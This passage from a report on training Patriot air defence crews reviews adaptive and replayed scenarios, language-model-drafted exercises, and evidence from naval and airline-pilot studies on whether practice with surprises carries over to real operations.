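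This could go badly wrong in air defence, because a crew that correctly left airliners alone would then meet fewer of them, and the share of hostile tracks would rise. Cooley and Oswalt would also adapt a scenario only after a trainee had performed a task badly several times. This sensibly guards against noisy data, but a rare event may occur only once in a session. For Patriot crews, they draw on earlier work that proposed measuring how quickly operators classify a track after detection. If this were the only measure, a crew that sensibly waited for more evidence would score worse.

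Another obstacle is simulated aircraft whose tactics are too good for the lesson. In *Requirements for Future SAFs*, Wray, Priest and colleagues (2015) examine the software-controlled friendly and enemy forces in military simulations. Developers usually judge these forces by whether they make good tactical decisions. In one example, a trainee pilot is meant to practise two separate interceptions, but an early defensive turn lets the second enemy aircraft catch up with the first. An operator can preserve the lesson by turning the second aircraft away, even though this is a poor tactical choice for the enemy.

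Wray and colleagues also describe behaviour that is realistic but ineffective, meaning the mistakes that real people make. Air defence crews need to see more of these mistakes from friendly aircraft. A simulated pilot who takes a short cut when low on fuel, or forgets to switch a code, gives the crew a difficult but believable decision. Crews rarely face difficult decisions when simulated pilots always follow the return corridor at the right height with a working transponder.

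In most simulators, instructors have to make such changes by hand. Wray and colleagues object that this distracts instructors from guiding the trainee. For a battery trainer working alone, a small library of plausible pilot mistakes might therefore be more useful than a complicated adaptive system.

### Replaying recorded air pictures

Replaying recorded data offers a different kind of realism. If a battery recorded its radar and data-link feeds on deployment, crews at home could practise on the same traffic, with the real proportion of friendly aircraft and the real sensor errors. Scenario writers would not have to guess how false tracks look over particular terrain.

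Difficult moments would still be rare. At 40 tracks an hour, an event that happens once in 1,000 tracks appears about once in 25 hours of recording. Software could search for mergers, changed labels and missing IFF replies, and trainers could extract the half hour around each one. But the software would find only the kinds of anomaly it was programmed to detect. The unit would also have to establish what each object was, perhaps from flight records, before it could give the crew reliable feedback.

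A recording cannot respond to the crew. If the crew asks the battalion about a track, someone has to play the battalion, and if the crew fires, the recorded aircraft flies on. Old recordings may also contain labels from software that the Army has since changed. Storing the data from before the software classified the tracks would solve this, because the trainer could run that data through the current software.

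Combining recorded traffic with scripted events avoids some of these limits. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from as early as 2002 that used algorithms to alter recorded air traffic and create conflicts between aircraft, and another that kept a person involved in the process. A scenario writer for air defence could use recorded traffic as the background and delay one returning jet by two minutes so that it merges with a simulated enemy aircraft. The writer would have to edit the jet's data carefully, or the crew might learn to spot its track because it looked cleaner than the others. No public account appears to describe a test of replayed air pictures with missile crews.

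### Scenarios drafted by language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing new scenarios. Gould and colleagues used them to write exercises for air traffic controllers, whose instructors also spend a lot of time designing scenarios by hand. The researchers represented each region of airspace as a network of points 20 nautical miles apart. Fast aircraft moved one point per step and slow aircraft one point every two steps. Two aircraft counted as interacting if they reached the same point at the same time or swapped points. The researchers gave a model the network and a written request. The model then placed the aircraft and was told to check its work for unintended conflicts.

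The researchers could then count the conflicts automatically. Across ten invented regions of airspace, GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on all four tests, which included placing up to 30 aircraft without any conflicts. Most models struggled to do better than random placement when asked to place ten aircraft with an exact number of conflicting pairs. The experiments cost less than $150 in total. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the failures of the weaker ones are weak evidence of what current models can do.

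An air defence version could use similar checks. A program can confirm that two tracks merge 45 kilometres from a port. If it can run the weapon's classification software, it can also confirm that a jet's path causes the software to label it a missile. It is much harder to check automatically whether the cues are enough for a good crew to reach the right decision. Experts would have to try the scenario, and the Patriot experts whom Graves and colleagues interviewed rarely agreed completely.

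Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, worked with scenario writers from the US Army's staff college to split scenario writing into steps and sort these by how much human involvement each needed. Models could write standard text without supervision, draft the positions of units for an expert to approve, and suggest options where the choice required creative judgement. The researchers demonstrated this on parts of an invented ground offensive. The models confused directions and misread the layout when maps were described only in words, so the researchers gave them simplified drawings instead.

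For an air battle, a model could write the airspace orders, flight schedules, intelligence messages and radio calls that surround a doubtful track. These need to agree with one another, because a crew may identify a returning jet from a schedule it read an hour earlier. Most battery trainers do not have time to write them. An expert would need to approve the flight paths, and a person should choose the surprise and decide what it should teach.

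Expert approval matters because a language model's mistakes can resemble deliberate surprises. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that unlikely scenarios can have training value, but acknowledges that models also produce nonsense. The paper is weak evidence because it relies partly on asking the chatbot Copilot about its own uses, but the distinction between unlikely and nonsensical scenarios is important. A crew can fairly be surprised by a cruise missile from an unexpected direction, but a simulated missile that turns more sharply than any real one can may teach them to blame the simulator whenever a track looks strange.

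Making scenarios easy to produce would also not guarantee variety. A model asked for a surprising air defence event will probably draw on published accounts of past accidents, and one of the best known involves a friendly jet labelled as a missile. Unless the scenario writer asks for something else, a crew could get the same surprise in most of several hundred new scenarios.

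## Whether practice with surprises carries over

Training transfers when people apply its lessons in a new situation or on the job. A crew that has learned to handle planted surprises in practice battles may still fire on a mislabelled friendly jet during a deployment. No public trial appears to have compared Patriot crews trained with and without surprises. The closest evidence comes from one small study of Patriot soldiers, several studies of naval and army officers, and experiments with airline pilots.

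### A desktop course for Patriot soldiers

Graves and colleagues built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer, an unclassified laptop course, around their list of situations that require a decision. Its five modules take place in a fictional war in the southeastern United States. A soldier views a series of still images of a radar scope, with the data on each track already gathered on one page. The program then scores the soldier's choices against the expert panel's answers.

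Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried it in a single session, spending an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the modules. Their average score fell from 76 percent in the first module to 48 percent in the last. The later modules were harder, so this decline does not show whether the soldiers learned anything.

Graves and colleagues measured learning by asking the soldiers to rate themselves. After the course, 18 soldiers rated how well they had understood 11 topics beforehand and how well they understood them now, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average rating rose for all 11 topics, and six of the increases were statistically significant. Those six topics mostly concerned setting priorities and anticipating what the enemy would do.

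The average for countering misclassified tracks rose from 3.7 to 4.3, but this was not among the six significant increases. Anticipating when one track would separate into several was among them, although its average rose by less. The division between the six topics and the other five therefore means little. None of the six would pass a strict correction for testing 11 topics at once.

Larger gains would still be hard to interpret. The soldiers gave both ratings after the course, so anyone who found the session worthwhile could show it by lowering the rating for their earlier understanding. No comparison group spent the same two hours on ordinary drills. A soldier can also feel more confident about misclassified tracks and still fire on the next one.

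The program's scores could have provided better evidence. If half the soldiers had taken the final module before the rest of the course and half after it, the difference between the two groups' scores would have measured learning without relying on self-assessment.

Even then, the scores would have measured agreement with the experts, not necessarily correctness. Some soldiers disputed the experts' answers, sometimes because their own battery followed different procedures. Two became visibly frustrated after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpy drones that the experts considered a much greater threat. The course also gives little practice in identification. Only two of its 15 problems have titles that mention an unknown or unidentified track, and most of the others concern attacking aircraft or missiles.

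Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the soldiers' decisions in real operations improved, and they recommend research that follows soldiers into those operations. Their study shows that Patriot soldiers will work through difficult decisions on a laptop, and 18 of the 20 found the decisions realistic.

### Critical-thinking training for naval officers

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy sponsored a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Some of its researchers tried to make routine skills automatic, to free officers' attention for harder problems. Others taught officers to recognise many different situations or trained teams to pass information to the right person in time. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson tested a course that taught officers to question their first impression of a track (*Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical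 Decision Making*, 1998).

They based the course on interviews about real incidents. In one, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF queries. Only its slow speed did not fit an attack. The ship's air defence officer tried to explain why a hostile aircraft would fly so slowly. A pilot searching for the ship by eye would not fly in a straight line, and one searching by radar would give off signals the ship could detect. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which seemed far-fetched. The officer held fire and warned the aircraft by pointing a fire control radar at it. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which identified the aircraft as friendly.

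The course taught this kind of reasoning as a routine. Officers built a story of what would have to be true if their assessment were right, tested it against the evidence, judged how many unlikely assumptions it needed, and made a plan in case it was wrong. To expose hidden assumptions, they imagined that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be false, then explained how the evidence could still look as it did. They also learned to act at once unless three conditions all held: they could safely wait, a mistake would be serious, and the situation was unusual.

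In the first trial, 40 officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island received 90 minutes of this training. Another 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. In the second trial, 35 officers from several services took a longer course over two weeks, which included practice on a simulator. This trial had no control group. In both trials, the officers watched a simulated air picture, which the researchers paused three times to ask about a particular track.

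Trained officers found more evidence against a proposed conclusion. In the first trial they listed an average of 1.4 items at each pause, compared with 0.9 in the control group. In the second, the average rose from 1.6 before training to 2.6 afterwards.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Cohen and colleagues compared the officers' assessments with those of the retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios. In one of the first trial's two test scenarios, 77 percent of trained officers agreed with him, against 43 percent of the control group. In one scenario in the second trial, agreement rose from 60 to 81 percent, although the improvement was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. In each trial's other scenario, training made no difference to accuracy.

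The scenario with the large improvement in the first trial featured an approaching track that might have been on a search and rescue mission or using the rescue as cover for an attack. The control group was more inclined to call it hostile, while the trained officers and the expert were more inclined to offer help. The trained officers may have judged the evidence better, but the course may also have made them slower to call anything hostile.

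These two effects would have very different consequences. The crew in the earlier example called 90 percent of hostile tracks and 20 percent of friendly ones hostile. It could reduce the second figure to 5 percent just by demanding more evidence before calling a track hostile, but it would then recognise only 68 percent of hostile tracks. If a trial counted only mistakes about friendly tracks, this change would look like a large improvement.

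Some evidence suggests that the course did not make officers indecisive. In both TADMUS trials, their confidence in their preferred assessment rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found that similar training for army officers neither reduced their confidence nor made them oversensitive to information (*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*).

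The naval tests were still much easier in some respects than a Patriot crew's job. Almost every track was marked "unknown" and did not answer IFF queries, so officers had an obvious reason to think carefully about each one. The researchers also chose which track officers examined and stopped the simulation while they answered. A Patriot crew has to notice for itself that one of 50 tracks is doubtful, and the track keeps moving while the crew thinks.

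The officers also took the test alone and could not fire, query a track or consult anyone. Cohen and colleagues were still testing a version for teams, in which officers challenged one another's assessments and the leader mentioned missing or conflicting evidence in regular updates. Challenging assessments in this way might have helped on *Gettysburg*, where people who had reason to object did not speak up forcefully.

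Later military studies offer limited support. *Critical thinking in tactical decision games*, a Dutch pilot study, combined this kind of training with short tactical exercises and reported that it met its objectives. At Fort Knox, army captains who repeatedly practised analysing tactical situations got better at quickly identifying the information they most needed. Both studies concerned ground command, where officers usually have more time than an air defence crew.

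### Airline pilots and unexpected emergencies

Researchers have tested practice with surprises most directly on airline pilots. Like Patriot crews, pilots supervise automation, practise emergencies in simulators and rarely face a real one. However, a pilot usually knows that an emergency is real once the aircraft behaves strangely, while an air defence crew may notice nothing strange when the system mislabels a track.

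The psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

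The pilots already knew how to respond to each emergency but had trouble recognising it when it did not begin as it had in training. This result supports the worry about rerunning battles. But every pilot had received conventional training, so the study did not test a remedy.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands later tested training with surprises on 20 airline pilots, split into two groups of ten, in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot made 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures. One group knew what would fail and when, and repeated the same kind of failure several times before moving on. The other group switched between kinds of failure, with varying timing and wind. Before the first run of each pair, those pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

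All the pilots then faced a new combination of failures. One engine lost power during take-off, the other faltered briefly, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that unpredictable practice can carry over to a new problem, because the groups flew for about the same time and practised the same kinds of failure. The sample was small, but chance alone would produce such a large difference less than one time in 100. One group had the missing warnings, the varied details and the mixed order all together, so the experiment cannot show which helped most.

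The pilots whose practice was unpredictable took longer to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly practice went could therefore have chosen the worse one. A battery could make the same mistake if it stopped using unannounced faults in training because its crews performed better without them.

### A general procedure for surprise

Instructors could instead teach people how to cope with surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a four-step procedure called COOL: calm down, observe the basic instruments, outline what might be wrong, and lead by making a plan and carrying it out. Another 12 practised the same failures without the procedure.

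In four test flights, the pilots who had learned COOL made better decisions. But their immediate responses were worse, and they sometimes used the procedure at the wrong moment, even though the researchers had told them to put flying the aircraft first. One test resembled a wrong missile label. A bird strike damaged a sensor and set off a false stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to stop producing enough lift. The pilots had to respond to the warning as though it were real and then work out that it was false.

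A Patriot crew could use a similar procedure for a doubtful track with a minute to spare, but it would be much less suitable for a large missile attack. Training that makes people worse at part of their job is a known problem in dangerous work. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025) studied its causes through interviews in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*. In air defence, the most serious example would be hesitation over real missiles.

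Pilots gave COOL a median rating of 4 out of 5. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), by Field, Boland and colleagues, tested an earlier procedure, which pilots rated 8.3 out of 10 on average. But Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task in that study was to carry out the procedure properly, not to make the best decision. High ratings are poor evidence that a procedure works, since the pilots who liked COOL were also the ones whose immediate responses were worse.

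### Noticing a problem and solving a new one

Practice with surprises might teach a crew to handle one particular anomaly, to notice that something is wrong, or to handle an anomaly it has never seen. A crew that learns one of these skills may not learn the others.

People can clearly learn to handle a particular anomaly. The 747 pilots handled their rehearsed emergencies perfectly, and the engineering students who had seen an automated aid miss faults were much better at catching the next fault it missed. This learning could save an aircrew if the same anomaly recurs in the same form on a real deployment.

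It is less clear that practice makes people better at noticing trouble. In the Delft test with several failures, the pilots whose practice had been unpredictable did not identify the failed engine or rudder significantly sooner than the others, though they were better at landing the aircraft afterwards. The trained naval officers found more conflicting evidence, but only when asked to look for it.

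Another experiment suggests that people may learn warning signs by watching a problem develop. Two groups of 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall. One group let the stall develop beyond the first alarms, while the other started from a paused simulation and recovered at once. The first group later recognised signs of a stall somewhat better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An air defence instructor could similarly let a crew watch a jet's speed, height and label change over several minutes before asking for a decision.

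The evidence on new problems is encouraging but clearly limited. The Delft test combined failures in a new way, but pilots could handle them using what they had practised about uneven engine power. Before that test, every pilot had also faced an unrelated fault, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified this fault or how well they said they understood it.

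With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The true difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The group with unpredictable practice identified the airspeed fault 18 seconds sooner on average, so a useful effect is still possible, but the result is not good evidence for one.

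For Patriot crews, this suggests that practice carries over when the new event depends on the same principle. A crew that has learned from merged tracks to ask whether information on the screen is still true might also question an old IFF reply. That practice might not help with a false track caused by interference, because the data are current but do not come from a real object. Hawley and Mares want crews to remember that the system can be wrong, but general doubt may not help much unless crews also know how to check.

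### Retention and real operations

All these trials tested people soon after training. The first naval trial finished in one day and the second within two weeks. The Delft pilots practised for about half an hour, then took their surprise tests in the same experiment. In one of the automation experiments described earlier, a week passed between training and test, but that is short compared with a deployment lasting months.

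These trials therefore don't show how often a crew would need to practise. Crews may remember how to check a label for longer than they remember what one scripted error looked like, but none of the trials tested this. A crew might also still know how to check labels but get out of the habit, especially after weeks in which every label it checked was correct.

Real events also differ from simulated ones in ways that training may not overcome. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, and those in the COOL experiment knew that the researchers were studying startling events. They used the full procedure in 90 percent of the test flights, but *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* cites anecdotal reports that pilots on real flights do not use such methods in full.

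Fear and sudden noise may be part of the reason. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, found that more severely startled pilots responded more slowly to a second task involving sounds. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* cites a real example, the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in New York State. When the aircraft unexpectedly stalled, the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system.

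Recent research has begun to look outside the simulator. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed airline pilots about using a method of this kind in real operations. A survey can show whether pilots remember to use the method and think it helped, but not what they would have done without it. It also misses problems that pilots never noticed.

Training is even harder to evaluate in air defence, because shootdowns are too rare to measure its effect. The four American cases described earlier span 36 years. A training method could halve the risk without anyone noticing for decades, and a useless one could appear to work because no friendly aircraft happened to be shot down for several years.

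### A test of readiness

A better measure would be a test in which the evaluators know what every track is and the crew does not. None of the published trials did this for a Patriot crew working together, but they suggest what such a test would need.

A test of whether practice carries over should use scenarios that the crew has not seen before and that someone outside its unit has written. Some events could repeat an anomaly the crew has practised, some could use the same principle in a different form, and some could be unrelated to anything in its training. Evaluators should report the results for each kind of event separately, since a high overall score might come entirely from familiar events. Global Cognition describes an experiment with a similar approach, in which students practised setting police priorities for criminal cases and then made decisions about traffic.

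The test also has to count both kinds of error. It could include 20 doubtful friendly tracks and 20 doubtful hostile ones, each with enough information for a careful crew to identify it in time. Evaluators would record how many friendly tracks the crew fired on, how many hostile tracks it let through and how long each decision took.

If all 40 doubtful tracks appeared in one day, the crew would quickly learn to expect them. Spreading them over ten eight-hour watches, with 40 ordinary aircraft an hour, would put four doubtful tracks among roughly 320 others in each watch. Fewer than 1 percent of all tracks would be hostile. A crew would probably meet even fewer doubtful tracks in reality, but at one per 1,000 aircraft, collecting 40 would take about 1,000 hours, so testers have to compromise.

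Testers could also place the same doubtful track in both a quiet watch and a heavy attack. A good crew should demand more evidence before firing during the quiet watch. If it fires just as readily in both, it has probably carried its expectations from the attack into the quiet watch. Testers would need several such pairs, since a single decision could easily be luck.

To find out whether practice with surprises improves these results, the Army would have to assign crews at random. Half could practise with varied, unannounced anomalies while the other half spent the same number of hours on ordinary battles. If crews fired on 20 percent of doubtful friendly tracks after ordinary practice and 10 percent after the new practice, a trial would need about 200 such tracks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With ten tracks per crew, the trial would need about 40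 crews in total, or two from each of 20 batteries, and more if some crews were much better than others.

The crews should take the test again after six months, with new events. Some should also face real aircraft that fly past unannounced with transponders off, while the launchers are physically unable to fire. Covert tests provided a similar check on the European airport's artificial threats. If Patriot crews with high simulator scores did no better than other crews when faced with real aircraft, the Army would have to change the simulator test before using it to certify anyone.
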